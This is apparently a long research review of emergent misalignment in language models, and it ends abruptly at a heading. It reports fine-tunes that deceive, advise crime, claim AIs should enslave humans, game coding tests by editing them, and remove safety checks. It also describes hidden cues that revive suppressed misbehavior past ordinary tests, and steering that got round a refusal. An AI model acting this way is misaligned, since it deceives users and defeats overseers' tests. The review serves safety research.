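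Context matters even without a deliberate trigger. Dubiński and colleagues reported that the share of misaligned answers from the insecure-code GPT-4o rose from 20% to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks.

### Other kinds of training data

Training on data other than code can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o in a system prompt to be evil and misaligned, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They deleted the system prompt and trained a new copy of GPT-4o on the 14,927 resulting lists, which often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The new copy gave misaligned answers too, mostly when the questions had the same format as the training data. Training on lists that GPT-4o had produced with a helpful system prompt, or with none, had almost no effect.

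Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the finding to ordinary advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and mathematics, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, whichever domain the answers came from, but training it on the correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because the grader counted absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and training on obviously wrong advice produced more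 such answers.

After supervised fine-tuning of this kind, the model might be broadly misaligned simply because it copied traces of bad intentions from its training data, which consisted of thousands of detailed answers written by another model that was told to be wrong. Reinforcement learning gives the model much less to copy. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that returned only a score and gave inaccurate answers higher scores. Broad misalignment appeared in many of the four domains they tried. They concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

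Misalignment also appears in models that have had no safety training. Wang and colleagues repeated their supervised experiments on a version of GPT-4o without safety training and found similar rates of misalignment. In reinforcement learning, the version of o3-mini without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the ordinary one. Betley and colleagues found the effect in a pretrained model that had received no further training before the experiment. That model answered every question with code, so they presented each question as part of a web application. They warned that the exact rates need caution because this made the test much closer to the training data.

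Fine-tuning on insecure code does not always cause broader misalignment. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on real human mistakes, including 6,000 vulnerable functions from public software. Misaligned answers appeared only alongside incoherent ones. Among models with no more than 5% incoherent answers, misalignment was below 1% for every human-written dataset. Something about the synthetic answers, perhaps their consistency, seems to matter.

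The training data don't have to be harmful to make a model misaligned on unrelated questions. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B on false answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer is Madrid, and an extremely wrong one is that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. When the false answers were about arithmetic, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the lowest level to over 60% at the highest. Models trained on correct answers gave misaligned answers at the normal rate.

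This is a dose-response relationship. It makes one fat-handed explanation, that the model is copying dangerous advice, much less plausible, since a wrong sum contains no such advice. But an answer that says the Eiffel Tower is in the sea may read like a joke or sabotage, so the levels differ in more than how wrong the answers are.

In a further experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained the model on false versions of 12 recent news facts, using two datasets that made the same false claim about each fact. The answers in the first dataset came from a model instructed to assert the false claim. Those in the second came from a model given a coherent story in which the claim was true. The researchers removed these prompts before training. The first dataset caused more misalignment than the second for 11 of the 12 facts. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses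 a model's activations to estimate whether a statement is true. Misalignment was greatest where the probe still rated the true fact well above the false one. For models trained on the first dataset, the correlation between misalignment and this gap in ratings was 0.96 across facts.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the misalignment comes from this inconsistency between what the model states and what it represents as true. If that is right, the trained behavior is better described as lying than as being wrong. But they measured the inconsistency without manipulating it directly, and the two datasets also differed in wording.

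### Reward hacking and the main counter-case

In reinforcement learning, *reward hacking* means scoring well without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program might edit the tests that check the program. This is a more realistic source of trouble than a dataset of deliberate mistakes, because it can happen without developers intending it.

Wang and colleagues studied two models that had learned to cheat in this way. They fine-tuned the first, GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of code that passed its tests by changing them, skipping them or hard-coding the expected results. The second, from the o3-mini family, learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on real coding tasks because its grader didn't detect when it modified the tests. By the end of training it tried to cheat about 80% of the time, while an identical model trained with a stricter grader almost never did.

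Both cheating models scored 0% on the misalignment test that the bad-advice models had failed. But Wang and colleagues found that both had become substantially more likely to confidently answer questions that needed tools they didn't have, and to remove safety checks when doing so would help them reach a goal. GPT-4o also invented more facts about events after its training data ended, though o3-mini did not.

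Training on insecure code raised both malicious answers and deception, while training on reward hacking raised deception but left malicious answers at zero. A single common cause does not easily explain these effects. They fail the matching-products test because one of the two products is zero and the other is not.

There are two reasons not to treat this as a refutation. First, the misalignment score has a strict cutoff, so a small rise in the common cause could have left it at zero while still showing up in the more sensitive deception tests. An internal feature that Wang and colleagues link to misalignment was more active in the cheating GPT-4o. Second, the two groups measured deception with different tests, so the products can only be compared roughly. A fat-handed change is also possible, because a model that makes its code look as if it passed a test has practiced misreporting its own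 work, which is close to claiming a result from a tool it doesn't have.

Other studies did find broad misalignment after reward hacking. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat in the company's production training environments. According to Dubiński and colleagues, these models became misaligned both in conversation and on *agentic* tasks, in which a model takes actions with tools. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent replication in a simple, openly available training environment, with four or five training runs per condition.

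OpenAI's and Anthropic's results probably disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI's 0% came from questions a user might type into a chat window, and its increases came from tests of deception and sabotage. Anthropic's tests included agentic tasks, where models have more chances to sabotage something. Both sets of results fit the view that learning to cheat leads to more cheating and sabotage, and less reliably to malicious conversation.

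### Keeping the bad behavior but not the spread

If spillover depends on how the training data present a behavior, changing the presentation should prevent it. *Inoculation prompting* does this by adding an instruction that asks for the bad behavior to the training examples, then removing the instruction when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) placed "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example of insecure code. The resulting models were much less misaligned on ordinary questions, but they still wrote highly insecure code on the test set, even without the instruction.

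The inoculated models write a lot of insecure code but don't give malicious answers. If writing insecure code directly made a model more malicious, with no underlying disposition involved, these models should give malicious answers too. A disposition that causes both behaviors explains this result more easily, because training with the instruction in place may have taught insecure coding directly without raising the disposition much.

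Timing gives a similar hint. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models fine-tuned on insecure code for 40 steps became misaligned, but stopping at step 8 kept the coding performance without the misalignment. In harder cases, models were still aligned when training stopped at 75–87% of their final task performance. Betley and colleagues were more doubtful about early stopping, because in their runs coding performance kept improving after step 40, when the secure and insecure models diverged in misalignment. In both papers, the trained behavior and the misalignment did not develop together, whereas they would have if one directly produced the other.

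Inoculation seems to work in reinforcement learning as well. Dubiński and colleagues report that it cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in MacDiarmid's experiments, and that Anthropic has begun to use it in training its Claude models. *Shallow Beliefs* also found that inoculation worked, but that training the model on synthetic documents to implant a belief did not give the same protection, although behavioral tests suggested that the belief had taken hold. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved inoculation to an earlier stage of training. In one version, the misalignment rate outside the training topic was 17%, compared with 41% without inoculation.

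But after inoculation, the bad behavior often still spreads and appears when the prompt contains a certain cue. Dubiński and colleagues tested the inoculated insecure-code models under several non-malicious system prompts. "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers, though it had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

Another experiment used a dataset whose answers match the biography of Adolf Hitler. After ordinary training on it, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in the training format. The researchers then tried inoculation, which meant including the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Most of the inoculated models almost never named Hitler when they had no system prompt, but they did in nearly all their answers when given the inoculation instruction again.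 Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also led them to name Hitler at a substantial rate, although the results varied greatly between training runs.

The cues appear to work by producing activations similar to those of the inoculation prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts with more similar activations were better at reviving a suppressed behavior, and that this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity between the texts did.

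The training method also affects how often misalignment appears. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false trivia answers, using either its own answers or those of another model. With the exact inoculation prompt present, 11.6% of answers were misaligned after training on the model's own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% after training on answers that included written reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier version of the experiment without reasoning. Written reasoning may help because it gives a harmless explanation for the wrong answer, such as that the user wanted one.

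These results make the evidence from inoculation harder to interpret. The suppressed disposition is still there, but a researcher who tests only ordinary questions would miss it. When the cue is present, the model again misbehaves broadly, with harmful advice, extreme views and deception on topics unrelated to the training. A shared cause would make these behaviors appear and disappear together in response to one cue, but so would training that taught each behavior separately and tied them all to the same cue.

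### Undoing the damage

If bad code strengthens a disposition that also causes other bad behaviors, good examples should weaken it, even when they come from an unrelated domain. Wang and colleagues tested this by further training a GPT-4o that insecure code had made misaligned, this time on correct answers. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, and the same number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

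The health result is more interesting because health advice has no obvious connection to code. Wang and colleagues also found that the model retrained on health advice wrote more insecure code than the model retrained on secure code. This is what we would expect if the original training had both a direct effect on coding and a shared effect on other behaviors, and health advice reversed the shared effect but left more of the direct one. On a broader set of tests, all the bad behaviors became less common, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

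A later experiment casts doubt on how easily models recover. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples realigned the model, and it stayed aligned when the risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the two sets similar in length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

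The model may have learned partly from length, so that training on long answers moved it away from the short, risky style without changing anything deeper. Rao and colleagues studied one model and mostly one kind of advice, so they haven't shown that length explains OpenAI's result, but any claim about a quick reversal now needs a control for length. Claims about the original spread of bad behavior need a similar control, because some of that spread could come from style if harmful answers are consistently shorter or blunter than harmless ones.

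Ordinary tests can also miss misalignment that remains after retraining. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it further on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, though they made up only 0.41% of the total. In MacDiarmid's models, safety training eliminated the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

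Mixing harmful data with harmless data can also leave misalignment that ordinary questions rarely reveal. When GPT-4o was trained on a mixture that was 90% insecure code, less than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25% when the system prompt resembled a coding task. Developers nearly always mix their data, so the problem would probably appear this way in practice.

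### What counts as another behavior

We can't tell from the spread of bad behavior alone whether a common cause exists, partly because it isn't clear how many behaviors these experiments measure. In their replies to reviewers, Betley and colleagues observed that in the datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, a user makes an innocent request and the assistant gives a harmful answer or, in the numbers dataset, one with bad associations. The eight test questions are also innocent requests. A model that has learned to answer innocent requests harmfully would do so in both training and testing, which would be one behavior on several topics.

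If so, the spread would show that the model learned the behavior in a general form, but it would give little evidence on whether flattery, deception and power-seeking share a cause. Similarly, a student who learns to cheat in mathematics and then cheats in history has shown the same habit in two subjects. The classroom control fits this reading well, because the user there asks for flawed code, so the model is not giving a harmful answer to an innocent request.

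This reading doesn't explain all of the spillover, some of which reaches behaviors that most people would count as different. A claim that AIs should enslave humans is hard to describe as bad advice, and the insecure-code models were also more willing to deceive. The reading also doesn't explain why cheating on coding tests should lead a model to remove safety checks.

But most of the main results are a single misalignment rate, which combines those behaviors. Wang and colleagues scored different kinds of misbehavior separately and found that different training sets produced different mixtures of them.

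## Whether the same behaviors move together every time

If one disposition produces several bad behaviors, every kind of narrow training should raise those behaviors in the same ratios. Checking this requires a separate score for each behavior rather than a single misalignment rate.

### Eight behaviors and thirteen kinds of training

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to measure such profiles. It has 3,202 test prompts, about 400 for each of its eight behaviors. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen harmful datasets, producing 104 fine-tuned models. The datasets include insecure code, false mathematics, flattering replies and bad advice about cars, careers and law.

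To measure only spillover, the researchers removed every test prompt whose subject appeared even once in the training data. For example, a model trained on false mathematics was asked no mathematics questions. This rule left only 54% of the prompts for the flattery dataset. They dropped any behavior with fewer than 100 prompts remaining. When a dataset trained one of the eight behaviors directly, they reported that behavior separately.

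A behavior that a model already shows half the time has less room to rise than one it never shows. Domingues and colleagues therefore divide each rise by the room available, which they call the headroom:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate after. Llama-3.3-70B gave deceptive answers 46.0% of the time before fine-tuning and, averaged over the datasets, about 69.7% after. The rate rose 23.7 points out of a possible 54, so Δ is about 0.44. The model's anti-human answers rose from 0% to 35.4%, so Δ is 0.354. Deception has the higher Δ even though anti-human answers rose by more percentage points.

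Within one model, the choice of scale makes little difference to the matching-products test, because changing the scale divides every entry in a column by nearly the same number. The choice matters more when we compare models, since their starting rates differ.

The table gives the average shift in each behavior after training on harmful answers and after training on good ones. CBRN means help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

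| Behavior | Harmful answers | Good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Anti-human attitudes | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Other dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| CBRN | 0.042 | −0.021 |

On average, training on harmful answers raised all eight behaviors, while training on good answers raised almost none, so fine-tuning by itself explains little of the spread. One exception was the secure-code control, which shifted Ministral-3-14B by 0.275 on average. It was also the only control that did not reuse the harmful dataset's prompts, so for this model some of the apparent effect of insecure code may come from training on code of any kind.

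### What the shared component measures

Domingues and colleagues measured how closely the eight shifts move together using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of variables that account for most of the variation. The largest component accounted for 77.5% of the variation and raised all eight behaviors at once. The *effective dimension* was 1.63, on a scale from 1 if the behaviors always moved together to 8 if they varied independently. When the researchers shuffled the data at random, it was 7.38.

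This is weaker evidence for a common cause than it looks. Before the analysis, Domingues and colleagues took each model's shifts on a dataset and subtracted the average shifts of all eight models on that dataset. They did this so that differences between datasets would not distort the correlations between behaviors. But the subtraction also removes each dataset's typical pattern of shifts, which we would need to compare. The remaining variation comes from differences between models trained on the same data.

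Suppose training on false mathematics mostly raises deception, training on bad legal advice mostly raises toxicity, and one of two models is three times as susceptible as the other.

| Training data | Model | Shifts in deception, toxicity | After subtracting the dataset's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| False mathematics | Susceptible | 0.9, 0.3 | +0.3, +0.1 |
| False mathematics | Resistant | 0.3, 0.1 | −0.3, −0.1 |
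| Bad legal advice | Susceptible | 0.3, 0.9 | +0.1, +0.3 |
| Bad legal advice | Resistant | 0.1, 0.3 | −0.1, −0.3 |

The two datasets have opposite profiles, so a single cause fails the proportionality test. The correlation between deception and toxicity is about −0.1 in the original shifts and 0.6 after the subtraction. The largest component then accounts for 80% of the variation, compared with the 50% expected if the two behaviors were unrelated. Its share can therefore be high even when every dataset has its own profile, as long as some models shift more than others on all the datasets.

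The real models differ in how much they shift. Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.565 on average, Llama-3.3-70B by 0.306 and Gemma-4-31B by 0.079. The eight models usually ranked in a similar order from one dataset to another, with an average rank correlation of 0.80. This could be because a disposition is easier to move in some models, or because some models generally learn more from the same amount of training. The 77.5% mainly reflects that models susceptible in one behavior tend to be susceptible in the others.

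Deception and CBRN followed the shared pattern least. The second-largest component was mostly deception (9.8% of the variation), and the third was mostly CBRN (4.1%). The two judge models also agreed least with a human rater on these behaviors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.44 and 0.36 for deception and 0.30 each for CBRN, against averages of about 0.6 over all eight behaviors. Some of the apparent independence of deception and CBRN may therefore be measurement error, though each agreement estimate rests on only 14 to 32 answers.

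### What a single rate leaves out

Another analysis in the same paper keeps the differences between datasets. Domingues and colleagues gave all 104 models the eight questions from the original insecure-code experiment and compared each model's misalignment rate with its full profile. The rate was a good guide to the overall size of the change (its correlation with the average shift was 0.84), but a worse guide to which behaviors had changed, leaving 40.5% of the variance in the profiles unexplained. It explained the least variance in deception (28%) and sycophancy (43%), compared with 79% in anti-human attitudes.

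Among the 1,317 pairs of models with identical misalignment rates, the behavior that differed most in a typical pair differed by 0.28, four times what resampling the test prompts would produce. Averaged over the eight models, insecure code and false mathematics both gave a misalignment rate of zero on the original questions, but insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 and false mathematics raised deception by 0.31.

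The 40.5% is weaker evidence against a common cause than it appears. The usual rate comes from eight questions and a strict cutoff, so it is a crude measure of any disposition. Even if one disposition drove all eight behaviors, a poor measure of it would leave much of their variance unexplained. The pairs also include different models, and a shared cause could affect the behaviors by different amounts in each model.

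A better test would measure how well a single set of loadings fits all thirteen profiles from one model. Domingues and colleagues report the component analysis only for the data with the dataset averages removed. Their closest result to this test is that deception had the largest shift in nine of the thirteen datasets. If the loadings were fixed, the same behavior should shift most every time, apart from noise and direct effects of the training. The result suggests a general tendency toward deception, along with effects that depend on the data.

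Sycophancy may fit badly partly because the label covers several behaviors. The shift was 0.25 for tailoring answers to a user's politics, 0.13 for agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and only 0.005 for backing down when a user asks "Are you sure?" Eronen raised the same problem about impaired concentration. A common cause could fit one of these behaviors well and still seem to fail on their average.

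### Models that hardly changed

Qwen3.8-27B had an average shift of 0.001, and none of its eight behaviors moved by more than 0.005. The researchers' architectural explanation is that the LoRA adapter missed much of the model. The adapter did not change the state-space weights, which 48 layers use instead of ordinary attention to carry information between tokens by keeping a running summary of the text.

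The training seems to have failed to teach Qwen3.8-27B the behaviors it targeted. Domingues and colleagues tested whether models trained on hallucinated or flattering answers had learned those behaviors, using questions on subjects absent from the training data. Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.995 on hallucination and 0.675 on flattery, while Qwen3.8-27B shifted by 0.000 and −0.001. The test is rough, with only 23 questions for hallucination and 71 for flattery. But if Qwen3.8-27B did not learn to flatter, its failure to become deceptive is not evidence about whether flattery and deception share a cause.

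Gemma-4-31B also barely learned its targets (0.010 and 0.053), and most of its other behaviors hardly moved. Deception, however, shifted by 0.425, a rise of about 12 percentage points from a starting rate of 70%, while hallucination moved by only 0.001. Either deception has a far larger loading than any other behavior in Gemma-4-31B, or the training changed it through a separate mechanism.

Spillover can also occur in state-space models. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Falcon Mamba-7B, which consists entirely of state-space blocks, and unsafe advice spread in it much as it did in other models. They updated every weight in their main experiments, which makes the adapter's limited reach a more plausible explanation for the Qwen3.8-27B result than the model's architecture alone.

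### One trait in several domains

Mukherjee and colleagues studied how far a single trait spreads from one subject to another. They trained five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice about cooking, cybersecurity, home repair and social life. They did the same for sycophancy, training on legal or medical questions. They also varied the learning rate, over six orders of magnitude, and other training settings so that some models learned the trait thoroughly and others hardly at all.

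The rate in the training domain predicted the rate elsewhere. The relation is a straight line after a *probit* transformation, which replaces each rate with its position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 16% becomes −1 and 84% becomes 1. In these units,

z_out ≈ α + β z_in

where z_in is the transformed rate in the training domain, z_out is the transformed rate in another domain, and α and β are constants for that pair of domains. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repair, the line explained 97% of the variance across all five models and all settings.

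One latent cause with a different threshold in each domain would produce such a line. Suppose a model gives unsafe advice in domain d whenever λ_d η plus some normally distributed noise exceeds a threshold t_d. The transformed rate is then

z_d = λ_d η − t_d

Solving this for η in the training domain and substituting it into the equation for another domain gives a straight line with slope λ_out / λ_in. The thresholds affect only the line's height. Suppose the loadings are 1 for medicine and 0.6 for home repair, with thresholds of 1 and 2. Raising η from 0 to 2 increases unsafe medical advice from 16% to 84% and unsafe home-repair advice from 2.3% to 21%. These increases look disproportionate in percentage points (68 against 19), but in probit units they are 2 and 1.2, which matches the ratio of the loadings. Comparing them in probit units tests proportionality while allowing for floors and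 ceilings in the percentages.

The line held up moderately well on new models. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it on four models and used it to predict the fifth. It explained a median of 94% of the variance for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice, where guessing the average would explain 0%. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the average. OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

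Other mechanisms could produce the same line. Most of the variation came from training settings, and a higher learning rate makes a model learn more of everything. If each domain had its own cause and more training raised all of them in step, the points would still fall on a line. The pattern also appears outside character traits. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model to answer factual questions about Wikipedia passages and found roughly linear probit relations between its scores on familiar and unfamiliar types of text. Earlier research had found the same for image classifiers and other systems. Unsafe advice about medicine and about home repair may also be one habit applied to two subjects.

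The slope also depended on which layers the researchers trained. From medicine to home repair, it was 0.63 when they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. If the slope were simply a ratio of loadings, it should not depend on which layers were trained. A direct effect on the trained domain would explain the difference. Training the last layers might teach the model to give bad medical answers while shifting the disposition less, so unsafe medical advice would increase with little change in other domains. For sycophancy, the slope was close to 1 in both cases, as it would be if all the domains were a single domain.

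Every line compares the trained domain with an untrained one, so the direct effects of training can distort any of them. A sharper test would compare two untrained domains, such as cooking and home repair, once after medical training and once after sports training. A common cause should produce the same line both times, while separate causes would do so only by coincidence or because the two kinds of training were similar.

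### Judges, thresholds and lost ability

Differences in profile could also come from the scoring. The threshold effect that Gupta and colleagues found can be large. For a model trained on bad legal advice, counting scores of exactly 30 as misaligned raised the misalignment rate from 26.9% to 42.0%. Most of this effect comes from taking the judge's single most likely score. When they instead averaged all the scores the judge considered, weighted by probability, the rate was 32.7% whether or not scores of exactly 30 counted. EMERGE uses this weighted method.

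Gupta and colleagues also showed that harmless training can produce apparent misalignment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on conversations about unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. An earlier study had reported about 4% after training on insecure code. A small rate is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison with harmless training. EMERGE's controls had an average shift of −0.023, so its shifts of 0.2 or more are much too large to be explained this way.

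Domingues and colleagues recomputed their results with fifteen combinations of coherence and alignment thresholds. The ranking of the eight models barely changed, and the two judges ranked them identically. But a common-cause test depends on the relative rates of different behaviors within each model, which these checks leave largely untested. A cutoff that catches most deceptive answers but few discriminatory ones would change the ratio of deceptive to discriminatory answers without changing which model ranked first.

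Mukherjee and colleagues rescored their models' answers with a different judge and the scoring rules from the original insecure-code study. On 547,156 matched answers, the share classified as unsafe fell from 25.4% to 4.3%, but the relation between domains on the probit scale stayed close to linear, with broadly similar slopes. The threshold model predicts this, since a stricter judge raises the threshold t_d in each domain, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

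Lost ability is a more awkward problem because it could look like a separate cause behind some of the behaviors. EMERGE's judges use a reference answer for only four behaviors: hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination. Forgotten facts would raise the scores for those four and leave the others alone. Training on bad legal advice did reduce ability, lowering the models' scores on science questions by 10.6 percentage points on average.

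Lost ability was probably a minor factor overall. Across the fine-tuned models, it correlated only weakly with the shift in each of the four reference-scored behaviors (at most 0.27 in size). The models trained on harmful answers lost only 1.5 points more ability than their matched controls, but their shifts on these behaviors were 0.28 larger. Ministral-3-14B is the most doubtful case because it had both the largest average shift and the largest loss of ability (6.7 points).

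Matched prompts can still produce answers that differ in length or style, so the surface features that Rao and colleagues warned about could also affect a dataset's profile.

### Shifts that ordinary questions miss

Removing test prompts that resemble the training data makes spillover easier to interpret, but it can also hide a change in disposition. In one experiment from *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless.

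The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the researchers changed "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to mention a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. For a question about making quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. Neither question was about cooking, so the bad behavior had spread to new subjects, but it still depended on a connection to the sea. The model's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions did not fall, so a loss of ability is unlikely to explain the misaligned answers.

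A benchmark can miss a change in behavior if it excludes the subject that triggers it. EMERGE removes prompts by subject, so it did not test its insecure-code models on coding requests, even though models trained on insecure code misbehave most when a question looks like a coding task. The low shifts in some of EMERGE's results may therefore mean either that the disposition did not change or that it changed only in contexts the benchmark excluded.

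If the disposition depends on context, this can affect the whole profile of results as well as produce zeros, because the disposition's level during a test depends on how closely the prompts resemble the training data. The deception prompts might resemble one dataset and the discrimination prompts another, so a single cause would produce different profiles after different training even though its loadings never changed. To check whether context explains the differences, researchers can add a cue from the training data to prompts on unrelated subjects, as Dubiński and colleagues did when they asked ordinary questions inside a code template. If the same eight behaviors rise in the same ratios once each model sees its own cue, the differences between the original profiles came from context.

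Another result is harder to explain by a single cause. As the share of insecure code in a mixture with harmless conversations increased, average misalignment under the code template rose steadily. But on some questions, including one about what the model would wish for, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell by too much to be noise. If insecure code strengthened a single disposition that made every bad answer more likely, misalignment should not fall on any question.

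## Steering the internal directions linked to personas

With behavioral tests alone, researchers can only infer a disposition from the behaviors it supposedly causes, and the results vary with the context and the scoring. Researchers with access to a model's activations can look there for the disposition itself. If they find a direction that seems to represent it, they can steer the model along that direction and see which behaviors change. Most candidate directions so far are *persona directions*, each linked to a kind of character, such as a malicious or toxic speaker.

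### Three ways to find a direction

A model fine-tuned on bad advice still gives many harmless answers. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) used this mixture to find a *misalignment direction*, by comparing the activations behind the two kinds of answer. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, reused the method. They averaged the fine-tuned model's activations over the tokens of each answer, so that a long answer counted no more than a short one. They then averaged over all the coherent misaligned answers, did the same for the aligned answers, and subtracted:

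v = μ_mis − μ_align

They repeated this at every layer and kept the layer that best separated the two groups. Both groups come from the same model, so v describes how its misaligned answers differ from its aligned ones, not what fine-tuning changed.

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions for traits without using a fine-tuned model. They started from a description of a trait and used opposite system prompts to make the model show the trait or avoid it. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows their method. The model answers 20 questions under each kind of prompt, and the researchers keep only answers that a judge model scores at least 50 out of 100 for both the requested trait and coherence. The *persona vector* is the average activation over the answers that show the trait minus the average over those that show its opposite. The method works only if the model will behave as the system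 prompts ask.

Both methods require someone to decide in advance what the direction should represent. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI instead searched a long list of directions learned by a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from its list. Each direction is called a *feature*, and the amount of it in the sum is how active the feature is. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features for GPT-4o's middle layer, of which 64 could be active on any one token. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the relevant representations to form at that stage.

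Wang and colleagues then gave the same 44 prompts to the original GPT-4o and to nine misaligned fine-tunes, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features at a strength of 0.4, relative to the typical size of the activations, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they tried fifteen strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest one that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

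| Method | Model | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | One misaligned fine-tune | Its misaligned and aligned answers | One direction per layer |
| Persona vector | A model that can play the trait | Answers under opposite system prompts | One direction per trait and layer |
| Sparse autoencoder | A model before and after fine-tuning | Activity of every feature on the same prompts | A ranked list of features, each with its own direction |

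The autoencoder learned its list of features before the fine-tuning, so this search can find existing features that fine-tuning strengthened but not new ones that it created.

### Choosing the dose

Increasing the steering strength can reduce the effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varied the steering coefficient from 1 to 20. Expression of the steered trait rose, peaked at a fairly low coefficient and then fell, while coherence dropped steadily towards zero. Finding no effect at one strength is therefore weak evidence that a direction has none, and a large effect means little if most of the answers are garbled.

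For this reason, researchers usually set a minimum level of coherence. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) used a coefficient of 2.0 and, for each trait, chose the layer that produced the strongest expression while keeping coherence at 50 or above. Coefficients from different studies are not comparable, because some multiply the raw difference between two averages and others are a fraction of the activations' typical size.

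Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) ran the broadest test of persona vectors in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. They extracted vectors for 53 traits in two open models and steered with each at strengths from 0 to 2.5. Of the 19 general traits, 16 responded to steering in Qwen3-8B, but only seven did in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Some traits hardly moved because they were already near the top of the scale. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering.

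Zeng and colleagues did not steer with random vectors, so we can't tell how much of each gain a random vector of the same size would have produced. They also scored each vector only on its own trait, so their results show that the traits can be steered but not whether steering one changes the others.

Their experiment on pairs of traits comes a little closer to the question. In Qwen3-8B, they steered with two vectors at once for all 171 pairs of the general traits. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both fell by more than 20 points in 40. But they applied both vectors at full strength, so some of the 40 drops may only mean that the combined steering was too strong.

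Extracting a persona vector can also fail because the model refuses to produce the examples the method needs, as gpt-oss-20b did when a system prompt contained the word "evil". Zeng and colleagues instead extracted the vector from a publicly available fine-tune of gpt-oss-20b with much weaker safeguards, then added it to the original model. The original model's average evil score rose to 61.6 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 44, so most answers were probably either very evil or not evil at all. The remaining refusals began in the model's written reasoning, where the model identified that it was heading towards harmful content and changed course. Something else in a model may therefore block the effect of a direction that strongly represents a trait.

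A trait name such as "evil" can cover several motives. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted "evil" vectors in several ways and had GPT-4.1 classify the motive behind each evil answer. In Apertus-8B, vectors extracted from dialogue produced more answers motivated by sadism, and many motivated by wounded pride. Two studies that both steer towards evil may therefore be changing somewhat different things.

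### The toxic persona feature

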